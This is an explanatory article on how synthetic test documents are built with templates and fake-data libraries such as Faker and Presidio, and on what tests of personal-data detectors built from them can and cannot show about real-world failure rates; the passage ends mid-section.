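# Synthetic Test Documents for AI Systems: Do Templates and Fake-Data Libraries Reveal Real Failures?

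## How are synthetic test documents made?

Synthetic test documents are invented contracts, invoices, letters, medical notes and other papers that developers use to test software that reads documents. The software is often an AI system, such as one that masks patients' names in hospital records or copies invoice totals into a database. Whoever invents a document decides what it contains, so the correct answers are known from the start. Real documents don't come with correct answers, but they are what the software will have to read in use, so a good score on synthetic documents is useful only if the software also does well on real ones.

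Developers use invented documents because they cannot get enough real ones. A hospital that wants to test a name-masking program needs notes that contain real names, and someone has to mark every name by hand. The hospital usually cannot share those notes with an outside developer, let alone publish them. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025), in *SPY*, faced this problem when they wanted a test set for detectors of personal data. Personal data, which researchers often call PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person, such as a name, an address or an account number. The real datasets that are available can contain few examples of it. Savkin and colleagues note that in a set of student essays from a public competition, only 24% of the essays contain any personal data, and six of the seven labelled types have fewer than 110 examples each.

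### Filling a template

The simplest remedy is a template: fixed text, or a fixed page layout, with marked gaps. Each gap is a slot, and each slot has a type, such as a name or a date. Here double braces mark the slots:

> My name is {{name}} and I live in {{city}}.

A fake-data library, which is software that returns random values of a requested type, supplies the contents. For Python the usual choice is Faker, "the de-facto rule-based generator for synthetic PII" according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026). A request for a name might return Margaret Boehm and a request for a city Hullport, which gives:

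> My name is Margaret Boehm and I live in Hullport.

The program builds this sentence from left to right. It copies the fixed words, and when it reaches a slot, it records how many characters it has written, adds the value, and records the count again. Counting from zero, the name fills characters 11 to 24 and the city fills characters 40 to 47. Those two spans and their types are the gold label, the correct answer used to score a system, and nobody had to read the sentence to produce it. A thousand more runs give a thousand more labelled sentences, but they all share the same fixed words.

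Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source toolkit for finding and masking personal data, includes a generator that works this way. A generator is the whole program that produces a set of documents, including its templates, its value lists and any noise it adds. Presidio's users can either supply templates or start from text in which people have already labelled the names and places, such as the research collections CoNLL and OntoNotes. With labelled text, the program replaces each labelled value with a slot, so that "My name is John" becomes "My name is [PERSON]", and then fills the slots as before. This gives more varied wording for less work, but the wording comes from the original collection and may be nothing like that of an invoice.

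A generator can produce many samples from a few templates, so even a large test set may have little variety in wording. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* reports that the test set supplied with one detector, openai/privacy-filter, has 100 samples built from seven templates. The problem is worse when a team also trains on generated sentences. If the example sentence above appears in both the training and test sets, a model can learn that whatever follows "My name is" must be a name, and do well on the test for that reason alone. Presidio's procedure therefore puts all samples from one template in the same set, whether training, validation or test.

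The labels are exact, but only for text that fills a slot. Microsoft's tutorial *Use Presidio + OpenAI to turn real text into fake text* prints many of the toolkit's own templates, including requests to a bank, letterheads and scraps of news. One has "ABC Business" in its fixed text, where it gets no label. A detector that marks those words as an organisation is arguably right, but the match is counted as a false positive. Other templates deliberately have no slots. One of them, "Capitalized words like Wisdom and Discipline are often mistaken with names", is there to catch detectors that flag every capitalised word.

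### Where the values come from

Faker groups its functions into providers, one for addresses, one for people, one for banking and so on, and many of these have versions for particular locales (a language and country). It stores some values whole, such as first names, and assembles others from parts. Its documentation prints five cities for US English, and Faker's *Locale en_GB* prints five for British English:

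| Parts | US English | British English |
|---|---|---|
| Surname + ending | Changchester | Reedchester |
| Prefix + first name + ending | West Tammyfort | West Denisefort |
| Surname + ending | Hullport | Bellport |
| Surname + ending | Howardborough | Evansborough |
| Prefix + first name | West Donald | West Bradley |

Both columns start from the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The patterns and endings match row by row, and only the personal names differ, because Faker makes British town names by putting British personal names into the American patterns.

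Addresses are built the same way, except that some of their parts are themselves built from smaller parts. A street is a personal name plus a street word (Christine Glen, Brown Plaza, Gibbons Tunnel), and a full address adds a building number, a city, a state and a postcode. One of Faker's sample addresses reads "48764 Howard Forge Apt. 421, Vanessaside, VT 79393". Each part is correctly formatted, but Vermont's real postcodes begin with 05, and no town called Vanessaside exists. Such invented towns can cause errors of their own. The same function occasionally returns a military mail address, which has a box number and no street.

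By default, Faker makes its names more realistic by drawing common ones more often than rare ones, so Gary appears more often than Lorimer. Its default email addresses end in example.com, example.org or example.net, which nobody can register. This keeps test messages out of real inboxes, but it also makes every address look alike. A team that sets the seed can regenerate the same test set later, provided it uses the same version of the library, because the maintainers keep changing the lists. For running prose, Faker generates little beyond mock Latin and random words, such as "Other hotel financial want nation", so any meaning in a templated document has to come from the template.

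The larger weakness is that Faker "samples each value independently", as Presidio's developers warn their users. *Synthetic Data Generation in Python*, a guide for UK government statisticians from Best Practice and Impact, includes a generated profile of William Jennings with the email address francescaharrison@example.com. The mismatch doesn't affect a detector that spots email addresses by their form, but it removes one of the best clues for a system that has to decide whether two documents concern the same person.

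Presidio's remedy is a component called RecordGenerator. The user gives it a table with one invented person per row, and it fills each sentence from a single row where it can, so that Mike gets mike1243@gmail.com. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) instead uses a function that builds each email address from the person's name in one of many plausible forms, and only rarely in the plainest one. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) extends the idea to a whole invented company, where each file's author is an employee in the company's records and the lines of a pricing worksheet add up to the value of the deal in the sales records. These are still templates, but the program decides the facts first and fills the slots from them.

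### Other ways to make a test document

In a model-written document, a large language model (LLM) writes the whole text. In surrogate replacement, the developer takes a real document and swaps only its sensitive values for fake ones. Many test sets mix these methods. The table gives rough judgements, and a careful team can get better results than the table shows for its method.

| Method | Control | Label accuracy | Cost | Privacy | Realism |
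|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and fake-data library | Full | Exact for slots, none for fixed text | Template writing, then almost nothing | Safe if the fixed text is invented | Low |
| Model-written | Partial, since the model may ignore instructions | Needs checking | A model call or more per document | Mostly safe | Fluent, sometimes stereotyped |
| Surrogate replacement | Low, since the real documents set the mix | Only as good as the search for sensitive values | High: access to real papers, plus checking | One missed value is a leak | Highest |
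| Model-written text with library values | High | Good if the model keeps the slots intact | Moderate | Mostly safe | Between the others |

Savkin and colleagues used the mixture in the last row and lost some control over the documents' contents in the final step. They had the model Llama-3-70B write legal questions and medical consultations with no personal data in them. The model then added placeholders for facts about the text's author, such as an email address, over two rounds because it struggled to add many at once. Faker filled the placeholders. Finally, the model added names, links and numbers that do not belong to the author, as decoys, but it also dropped some of the existing personal data. In the legal texts, the average count of each type per text fell from 1.14 to 0.89.

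Using an LLM to fill the slots makes the labels less accurate. In the Microsoft tutorial, gpt-3.5-turbo (a long-superseded model) fills Presidio's templates in place of Faker. One template begins "I am", followed by a slot for a woman's nationality, and the model wrote "I am Marianna Montenegro". A program that labels text by slot type would label that name as a nationality. Although the prompt requested names from diverse countries, the model produced "John Smith" at least five times.

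The hard part of surrogate replacement is finding every real value. *CuratorKIT* (2026) automates the process, using Presidio to detect real values and Faker to replace them. It gives each name the same substitute throughout a sample so that the text stays coherent. Any value Presidio misses stays in the text. Savkin and colleagues consider missed values the main drawback of surrogate replacement, but see an advantage in how it keeps the character of the original data.

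*RealDocBench* (2026) avoids using private completed paperwork by filling real official forms, which are public when blank, with the details of invented people. A program types the values into the form's electronic fields, or, if the form has none, an image-editing model adds them as handwriting or stamps. The resulting documents have authentic layouts, and the answers are known in advance.

### What the tests measure

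The systems most often tested are detectors of personal data. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, compares Presidio, the language-processing library spaCy, and a small prompted LLM. A second group extracts fields from forms and identity papers. *IDSPACE* (2026) generates identity documents for testing fraud checks and lets the user request equal numbers from each gender, age or ethnic group, a balance that few real collections would have.

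A third group consists of question-answering systems that search a store of documents. *LeakSealer* (2025) tests whether such a system reveals private details by filling the store with emails, invoices and prescriptions about fictional people, generated with another library, barnum. Other tests involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using files, websites and other software. *WebPII* (2026) puts Faker's values into copies of web pages to test whether a program can spot personal data on an agent's screen. *AgentLeak* (2026) gives agents records with fake card and social security numbers and checks whether the numbers leak. The card numbers pass the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic test that real card numbers satisfy, because a detector that uses the test would skip numbers that fail it.

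For detectors, scoring comes down to three counts: true positives (TP, items the system rightly flags), false positives (FP, things it flags wrongly) and false negatives (FN, items it misses). Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* gives the standard formulas:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's detections that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the true items that it finds.
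- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a test set has 100 synthetic letters with one name in each. In 80 letters the name follows the label "Name:", and in 20 it appears in the middle of a sentence. A detector finds 76 of the labeled names and 14 of the names in sentences, 90 in all, and also flags 30 words that are not names. Its recall is 90/100, or 0.90, its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.82.

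The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers being averaged. When Savkin and colleagues ran Presidio on the names in their legal questions, recall was 79.4% but precision was only 17.9%, because Presidio flagged the decoy names along with the authors' own. F1 was 29.2%, whereas a plain average would have been nearly 49%. For personal data, a missed name usually does more damage than a false alarm, so Microsoft recommends F2, which gives recall more weight. In the example of the 100 letters, F2 is about 0.87.

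All of these scores depend on what is in the test set. Suppose the company's real letters reverse the mix, with 20 names after a label and 80 inside sentences. The detector still finds 95% of the names after a label and 70% of those inside sentences, but that is now 19 plus 56 names, so recall drops to 0.75 even though the detector has not changed. This kind of difference between the mix of documents in a test and the mix in actual use is called distribution shift.

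Precision can also change. The texts in *SPY* contain six or seven pieces of personal data each on average, while three in four of the student essays contain none. If only one real letter in four contains a name, the detector has to process 400 letters to encounter 100 names. With the original mix of name positions and the same rate of false alarms per letter, it still finds 90 of the names but raises 120 false alarms, so its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

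## Must test documents resemble real ones to reveal failures?

The synthetic letters in the last example gave a misleading overall score, but they still exposed the detector's weakness with names inside sentences. A test can aim to find a failure or to estimate how often it will happen in use, and the documents must meet different requirements for each aim.

A test document can reveal a failure as long as it contains the condition that triggers it. If a detector misses names typed in lower case, an invented letter signed "margaret boehm" can reveal the problem as well as a real one would, even if it comes from a Vermont town that doesn't exist. To estimate how often the failure will happen, the developer also has to know how common lower-case names are in the letters the system will receive, which can't be learned by inventing more letters.

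Software engineers drew this distinction long before anyone tested language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the search for failures "debug testing" and the assessment of reliability "operational testing". Debug testers choose inputs that target suspected weaknesses in the program, while operational testers draw inputs from the same statistical distribution as in real use and record the failures that occur.

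### Turning test results into a failure rate for real use

Suppose a company knows what share of its incoming documents belongs to each type, and how often its system fails on each. The overall failure rate is then:

> overall failure rate = sum over document types of (share in use × failure rate for that type)

Frankl and colleagues define a program's failure probability with the same sum, taken over single inputs instead of types. Here is an example with three types, the last being notes full of abbreviations:

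| Document type | Share in use | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Scanned | 20% | 8% | 1.60% |
| Shorthand | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |
| All documents | 100% | | 4.95% |

A developer who tests only clean documents will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, about a tenth of the true figure. One who tests equal numbers of each type will measure 12.8%, more than twice the true figure. The second developer can correct the result by reweighting it, which means multiplying each type's failure rate by its share in use instead of by one third. This gives 4.95%. The first developer can't do this because they have no failure rates for the other types.

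The equal mix also gives a more precise estimate than a random sample of real documents, because it includes more of the rare and difficult ones. With 1,000 independent documents, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.47 percentage points for the reweighted estimate and about 0.69 for the random sample. So a test set with the wrong proportions can still give a good estimate, provided the developer knows the real proportions.

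The developer has to get those proportions from real documents, though sorting a sample of them into types takes much less work than labelling every name. The synthetic documents of each type must also be as hard for the system as the real ones. If the artificial scans are too clean, so that the system fails on 2% of them instead of 8%, the reweighted total drops to 3.75%, and the developer can't detect the error from the calculation alone.

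Reweighting also cannot account for a document type that nobody thought to include in the test. Suppose 5% of the real documents have handwritten corrections in the margins and the system fails on 60% of these, while the other three types keep their relative proportions. The true failure rate is now 7.7%, but the reweighted test still gives 4.95% because it has no results for documents with handwritten corrections. If the developer had sorted a sample of real documents and found that 5% fitted none of the three types, they could at least have calculated a range for the overall rate, from 4.7% if the system handles all the unfamiliar documents to 9.7% if it fails on every one. To narrow the range, the developer has to test some of the unfamiliar documents.

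### Why 1,000 documents may be worth only 20

Documents made from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so estimates based on them are usually less precise than the number of documents suggests. If a detector misses the name in "The undersigned, Gary Evans, hereby consents", it will probably miss many of the other names the generator puts in the same slot.

Statisticians call a group of related items like this a cluster. They describe how similar the results within it are by a correlation, which here runs from 0, when the fills of a template pass or fail independently, to 1, when they all pass or all fail. If every template has the same number of fills, a standard formula gives the cost of the clustering:

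> design effect = 1 + (fills per template − 1) × within-template correlation

Dividing the number of documents by the design effect gives the number of independent documents that would produce an equally precise average. With 10 templates, 100 fills of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, so the 1,000 documents give an average about as precise as 20 independent documents would.

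Adding templates helps much more than adding fills. Even a million fills of the same ten templates would be worth only 20 independent documents, because the total can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation. But 1,000 documents made from 100 templates, with ten fills each, are worth about 182. At the same correlation, the detector test set described earlier, which has 100 samples from seven templates, is worth about 13.

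The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the effect of clustering on three tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, each based on one passage. Accounting for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had only about 1,030 independent questions. MGSM is perhaps the closest of the three to a templated test, because it repeats the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages. Its standard error was 1.88 times as large. For RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

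Miller's method estimates the standard error from how much the scores within each cluster vary together. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead resamples whole clusters. For a templated test, it repeatedly draws a random set of templates, with all their fills, and records how much the score changes between draws. Ten templates give either method little data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals can fail on small clustered tests even after correcting for clustering, and highlights a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

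The extra fills are more useful for finding failures. A detector may recognise "Margaret Boehm" but miss a surname that is also the name of a town. Filling a template with 100 different names tests the detector on all of them, but only with one wording.

### What a test without failures rules out

Even if the system makes no errors on the 1,000 documents, its true failure rate could be above zero. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For 1,000 documents, that limit is about 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, often called the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication.

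The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. A system that fails at rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of processing n independent documents without failing. The limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%, which is roughly −ln(0.05)/n when p is small. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The calculation requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes, and documents generated from the same template are not independent. If the 1,000 documents provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, the limit is about 14% instead of 0.3% (using the full formula, because 20 cases are too few for the shortcut). The developer can't estimate the correlation from the test when every document passes, because the results have no variation to measure.

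Even with 1,000 independent documents, the limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of document the generator makes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, likewise bases the limit on the patient population studied. Suppose the system in the earlier example never failed on clean documents and was tested on 1,000 generated clean ones. The developer could correctly claim a failure rate below 0.3% for such documents, but in use the system would still fail on 4.6% of everything it received, because of the scans and the shorthand.

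### Sampling by expected use, or dividing into classes?

Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about which inputs to test. One approach is to copy real use. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) starts from an operational profile, a list of a program's inputs and how often each occurs. The tester chooses cases in those proportions, records how long the program runs between failures, and continues until the failure rate estimated by a statistical model reaches an agreed target. The rate at the end of testing should then match the rate in the field.

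Musa and Ackerman also allow testers to leave out repetitive cases that are unlikely to cause new failures, so that failures appear faster than they would in use. In their worked example, this doubles the failure rate, so they halve the measured rate to predict the rate in the field. This is a crude reweighting that applies one correction to the whole test. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, adds the practical argument that if the schedule cuts testing short, the most-used operations will already have received the most testing.

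The other approach, partition testing, divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. If the system handled every input in a class the same way, one would be enough. A set of templates for typed letters, scanned forms and abbreviated notes follows the same idea. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) found that partition testing did not work much better than picking inputs at random, although most engineers had expected it to.

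*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a simulation in which, in one version, the program had 25 classes of input. Each class had a 2% chance of failing almost always, and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. Partition testing used one input from each class, and on average 32 random inputs did as well. Since random testing doesn't require anyone to devise classes, running the seven extra tests could easily take less work.

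Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, then investigated when partitioning does help. According to Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, they proved that it beats random testing if all the classes are the same size and each gets the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended the result to classes of different sizes, as long as each class gets tests in proportion to its size. The advantage can be small, though. With the three document types from before and only ten test documents, the chances of seeing at least one failure are:

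| Ten test documents | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from real use | 39.8% |
| 7 clean, 2 scanned, 1 shorthand | 42.8% |
| 10 shorthand | 97.2% |
| 10 clean | 4.9% |

Dividing the documents in proportion to use gains three percentage points. Guessing correctly where the system is weak gains far more, but guessing wrong is worse than not guessing. Hamlet and Taylor varied the simulation in many ways and reached much the same conclusion, that partitioning had a clear advantage only when it put more tests where failures were likely. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which adds tests for any routine that was written by an inexperienced programmer, has failed before or makes a developer uneasy. The equivalent for documents would be extra templates for the layouts that customers complain about.

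Supporters of sampling by use reasonably reply that finding failures may do little for reliability. Frankl and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has one large fault (in their terms, a region of failing inputs), causing failures in 1% of uses, and five small ones, causing failures in 0.1% each. Before testing, the program fails 1.5% of the time. The developer can run six tests and fix whatever they reveal. Bringing the failure rate down to the developer's target of 1% or less requires fixing either the large fault or all five small ones.

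With six inputs drawn from real use, the developer has only a 9% chance of finding anything and a 6% chance of reaching the target. A debug tester with good intuition might aim one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester will find something 97% of the time but reach the target only 4% of the time, because they mostly find small faults and have one chance to hit the large one, compared with six under random sampling. With perfect intuition for the small faults, however, the debug tester always reaches the target. Frankl and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but it shows that reaching the target depends heavily on which failures the tests find.

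One argument for writing test documents on purpose is that some failures are too rare to find by sampling real use and too serious to ignore. If shorthand notes made up 0.1% of the documents instead of 10%, 1,000 documents drawn from real use would have only a 26% chance of including a shorthand failure. Ten shorthand notes written for the test would still have a 97% chance. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a failure as important only to the extent that it is frequent. A hospital would have reason to disagree if the rare notes came from its psychiatric ward and each failure exposed a patient's name. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing but consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures.

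But passing such tests is weak evidence of reliability. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests on inputs drawn from real use. They particularly distrust a release test assembled from old debugging tests, because the developers have already fixed the failures those tests exposed, and passing them again shows little. The same applies to a set of templates that a team has been fixing its system against for a year.

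Sampling by use requires finding out how the system is used. Frankl and colleagues note that even a rough operational profile takes considerable effort. For private documents, it also takes permission to look at them. Still, a developer can often get a rough count of document types, which removes much of the conflict between finding failures and estimating how often they will happen. The developer can fill the test set with documents suspected of causing failures, then reweight the results by type to estimate the failure rate in use. Partitioning by class is then a good way to collect the data, and the operational profile supplies the weights. Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, but covering arrays (compact sets of combinations) can reduce the number of tests.

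### Templates as tests of language systems

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this kind of deliberate testing to language systems with a method and software tool called CheckList. The user lists the abilities a system needs, such as coping with negation, typing errors or names, and writes tests for each. Many of the tests come from templates. To test a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, one template is:

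> I {{negation}} {{positive verb}} the {{thing}}.

The tool fills the template with every combination of values from short lists, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial system at the time failed on 76.4% of these sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues call tests that use sentences like these, with a known correct answer, minimum functionality tests. CheckList has two other kinds, which can use unlabelled real text. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. When the researchers replaced one place name with another in real tweets about airlines, Google's prediction changed noticeably in 20.8% of cases. A directional test makes a change whose effect is predictable. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's score went up in 34.6% of cases. Because these tests leave most of each tweet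 unchanged, their inputs resemble real text much more closely than template sentences do.

The researchers also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews to judge sentiment. On real review sentences containing a negation, BERT failed 8.5% of the time and RoBERTa 6.1%. On templated sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a neutral phrase separated the negation from the opinion, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%.

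Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original dataset can mislead, and for BERT in particular the contrast is hard to dismiss. But the two sets of figures are compatible, because a model can fail on most negations of these forms and still have a high average if reviewers seldom write them. The templates reveal the weakness but don't show how often it matters, and few customers put an unrelated remark, such as the day of the week, in the middle of a complaint. The change of subject from films to airlines may also have added some errors. All these models are long out of date, so the rates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

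CheckList did help people find problems they had missed. A Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment system spent about five hours with it. The system already had many customers and its own tests for negation, yet the team found many bugs it had not known about. In a second study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers split them into three equal groups:

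| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and template tools | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The figures are averages per person. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a later check by someone else gave nearly the same totals. Most of the improvement came with the list of abilities. The template tools multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to mean much with six people per group. The tools may still have helped in some cases. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without them often tested the right ability, such as negation, but missed the bug because their examples were too similar.

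## What do templated tests find, and which of the failures are false?

Ribeiro and colleagues used templates to look for weaknesses in sentiment programs. *Mind the Gap* tests three detectors of personal data with templates that imitate careless typing. All three miss more personal data in these texts than in tidy ones. Some of those misses would also happen with real messages, but others may be false failures, meaning errors that a system makes only because the test document is unlike any real one.

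### Tidy templates and messy ones

Faker supplies the values that fill the templates in both sets. The tidy set has 100 short texts from 10 templates, all correctly punctuated and capitalized. The messy set has 560 texts covering seven kinds of careless or confusing writing, each with eight templates filled ten times. Some texts run sentences together, some are chatty, and some use shorthand such as "nm: John addr: 123 Main NY". Others contain typing errors, mix Spanish into English, pack many types of personal data together, or use ambiguous words, as when someone at Amazon has a manager called Alexa.

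The three detectors work in different ways. spaCy's model learned from annotated text to label each word by its context. Presidio uses fixed patterns for things like card numbers and relies on spaCy for names and places. Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM from 2024, is prompted to list the personal data in the text. A detection counts as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the labelled words at all.

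| Detector | F1, tidy | F1, messy | Recall, tidy | Recall, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.853 | 0.706 |
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.787 |

Precision hardly changed, so the messy writing mainly caused missed items and not extra false alarms. The table doesn't rank the detectors, because spaCy's scores cover only names and locations, while Presidio's cover eight types of data and Qwen's cover nine. The separate recall figures are more informative:

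| Type of value | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| IP address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.3% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
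| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Street address | not scored | not scored | 100% | 98.1% |

spaCy's own recall for names and locations is identical to Presidio's, as one would expect when Presidio gets both from spaCy. When *Mind the Gap* reports that locations defeat all three architectures, the evidence really comes from two.

Several of these failures don't depend on how realistic the documents are. Presidio can't find "eugenewalker at example dot com" because its pattern requires an @ sign, so it would also miss a real address written that way. Its date recogniser flags bare numbers such as 6574, so about half of the dates of birth it reports in the messy set are wrong. In text without punctuation, spaCy marks "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as a single name, including her veterinary degree and the label for the next item.

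Qwen's failures, by contrast, are real errors, though a newer model might well avoid them. Qwen often labels card numbers as social security numbers, which have nine digits. The example in *Mind the Gap* has 16 digits and passes the Luhn checksum, so nothing about the number itself justifies the mistake. On 14 of the 560 messy texts, Qwen's output wasn't valid JSON, the format the prompt requested, and the researchers' program could extract nothing from it.

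The phone numbers Presidio missed are harder to judge. One is "+1-766-693-8011x84895", which ends in a five-digit extension. People do write extensions, but a developer would have to look at real messages to learn whether they write them this way often enough to matter.

The low recall for names on the tidy set should also be interpreted with caution. Qwen's 73.3% is consistent with 24 misses among 90 names, and because each template supplies ten texts, two or three awkward templates could account for nearly all of them. The tidy and messy sets also use different templates, so comparing them mixes the effect of messiness with the effect of wording. A better test would use a tidy and a messy version of each sentence, both filled with the same values.

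### Towns that no detector has heard of

Locations have the lowest recall in the messy set, at about 46% for each detector. *Mind the Gap* attributes this partly to Faker's invented towns. The detectors almost never found names like "Salaston", "Kellieborough" and "Figueroahaven", which would not have appeared in their training data. Faker builds many of its town names from personal names, and spaCy and Presidio often mistook "East David" and "South Melissaside" for people. Each such mistake counts twice, as a missed location and as a false alarm for a person.

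These may be false failures. A detector can recognise "Boston" in almost any context because the name is so common in its training data. It can recognise "Salaston" only from the ending and the surrounding words, and the messy templates remove many of the words that would help. The detector might find a real town's name in the same message.

The tidy set also contains Faker's towns, and spaCy found 72.5% of them and Qwen 93.8%, so a detector can find many invented towns when the writing is tidy. This partial check rules out invented names alone as the cause of the drop between the two sets.

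The comparison doesn't rule out that the drop comes from the combination of invented names and messy writing. The detector may find a town if either the name is familiar or the sentence is clear, and miss it only when neither is true. In that case it would still find real towns in messy writing, and most of the drop would be false. The comparison also doesn't explain why spaCy misses more than a quarter of the towns even in tidy text.

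Qwen's score also drops because it divides addresses differently from the answer key. Given "i live at 6766 Felicia Shore Apt. 512 Ricebury", it labels everything from the house number to the town as one street address. The answer key has a separate location label for "Ricebury", so this counts as a miss, although most people would say the town is part of the address. A program that masks whatever Qwen finds would still hide the town. A more forgiving scoring rule would change this result, but using real town names would not.

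Earlier experiments show that swapping names alone can greatly lower a system's score. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, kept real sentences from news, conversations and blogs and replaced only the names, using Faker. With American personal names, one spaCy model's F1 for people fell only from 93.5% to 92.1%. Replacing all place names with names from Faker's Irish locale cut its F1 for places from 95.6% to 73.5%. Two other systems lost about 27 points each.

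They suspect the systems had memorised place names more than personal names. About 76% of the words in the test's original place names also appeared in the training data, compared with 61% for personal names. So the original score may be too high for a company whose letters mention places the detector has never seen.

But the experiment doesn't show that the failures are false. The example Vajjala and Balasubramaniam print replaces Beijing with Galway, a real city. Some other replacements were probably odder, since the category includes countries as well as towns, and every word after the first in a multiword name became a place-name suffix. In another of their tests, Thai women's names lowered the spaCy model's F1 for people to 83.6%. Many people have Thai names, so a detector that misses them has a real problem, even if such names were rare in its training data.

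### A rerun with real place names

Rerunning the test from *Mind the Gap* with real towns would show how many of the misses come from Faker's made-up town names. The rerun would keep all 66 templates and every other value the same. It would need two lists of real places, one of well-known cities and one of small towns drawn at random from an official register, with each place matched to the state in the text. Without the small towns, the test would measure only how well the detectors have memorized famous cities such as Boston and Seattle, and many real addresses are in little-known places.

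The table shows spaCy's actual results and two imaginary outcomes of the rerun:

| Towns | Recall, tidy | Recall, messy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faker's, as measured | 72.5% | 45.7% | 26.8 points |
| Real, imaginary outcome 1 | 95% | 68% | 27 points |
| Real, imaginary outcome 2 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

In the first outcome, messy writing does as much damage with real towns as with invented ones, so the warning about messy text stands. In the second, most of the drop comes from Faker. If real towns gave the same two figures as Faker's, the invented names would have done no harm. The small towns might give results close to Faker's while the famous cities did much better. Invented towns would then be a fair substitute for obscure ones, and a developer would need to know how many customers live in obscure places.

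Invented text can also hide failures. In the messy texts that *Mind the Gap* prints, the inserted values often keep their capital letters even when the words around them have lost theirs. A person who types "i live at" would probably type "felicia shore" in lowercase too. *Mind the Gap* suggests that capital letters help spaCy recognise people's names, so the 95.1% recall for names could be too high for messages typed without capitals.

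The messy set shows which kinds of messiness can cause failures, but it can't provide a failure rate for real use because its messiness also comes from templates. Its makers decided what careless writing looks like and gave each kind the same number of texts, so the set doesn't show how common each kind is. The 80 texts of each kind also come from only eight templates. At the within-template correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, they provide about as much information as 15 independent texts.

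*Mind the Gap* goes further, warning that because Qwen missed 21.3% of items, an organisation processing thousands of documents a day could leave hundreds or thousands of items exposed daily. But that percentage depends on the invented mix of texts, and it includes towns that Qwen found as part of an address and card numbers that it found under the wrong label. A program that masks every detection would hide both. The overlap rule, however, counts a name as found even if only half of it is covered, which makes the detectors look better than they are. The true exposure could therefore be higher or lower than the paper's estimate.

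### Tests that need exact answers

Templates work best when a test needs an answer key that nobody could produce by reading real documents. Suppose an employee asks an AI system for the rent on a lease that doesn't exist. The system should say it can't find the lease. To score that answer, an evaluator has to be sure the lease appears nowhere in the files, which for a real archive would mean someone reading everything.

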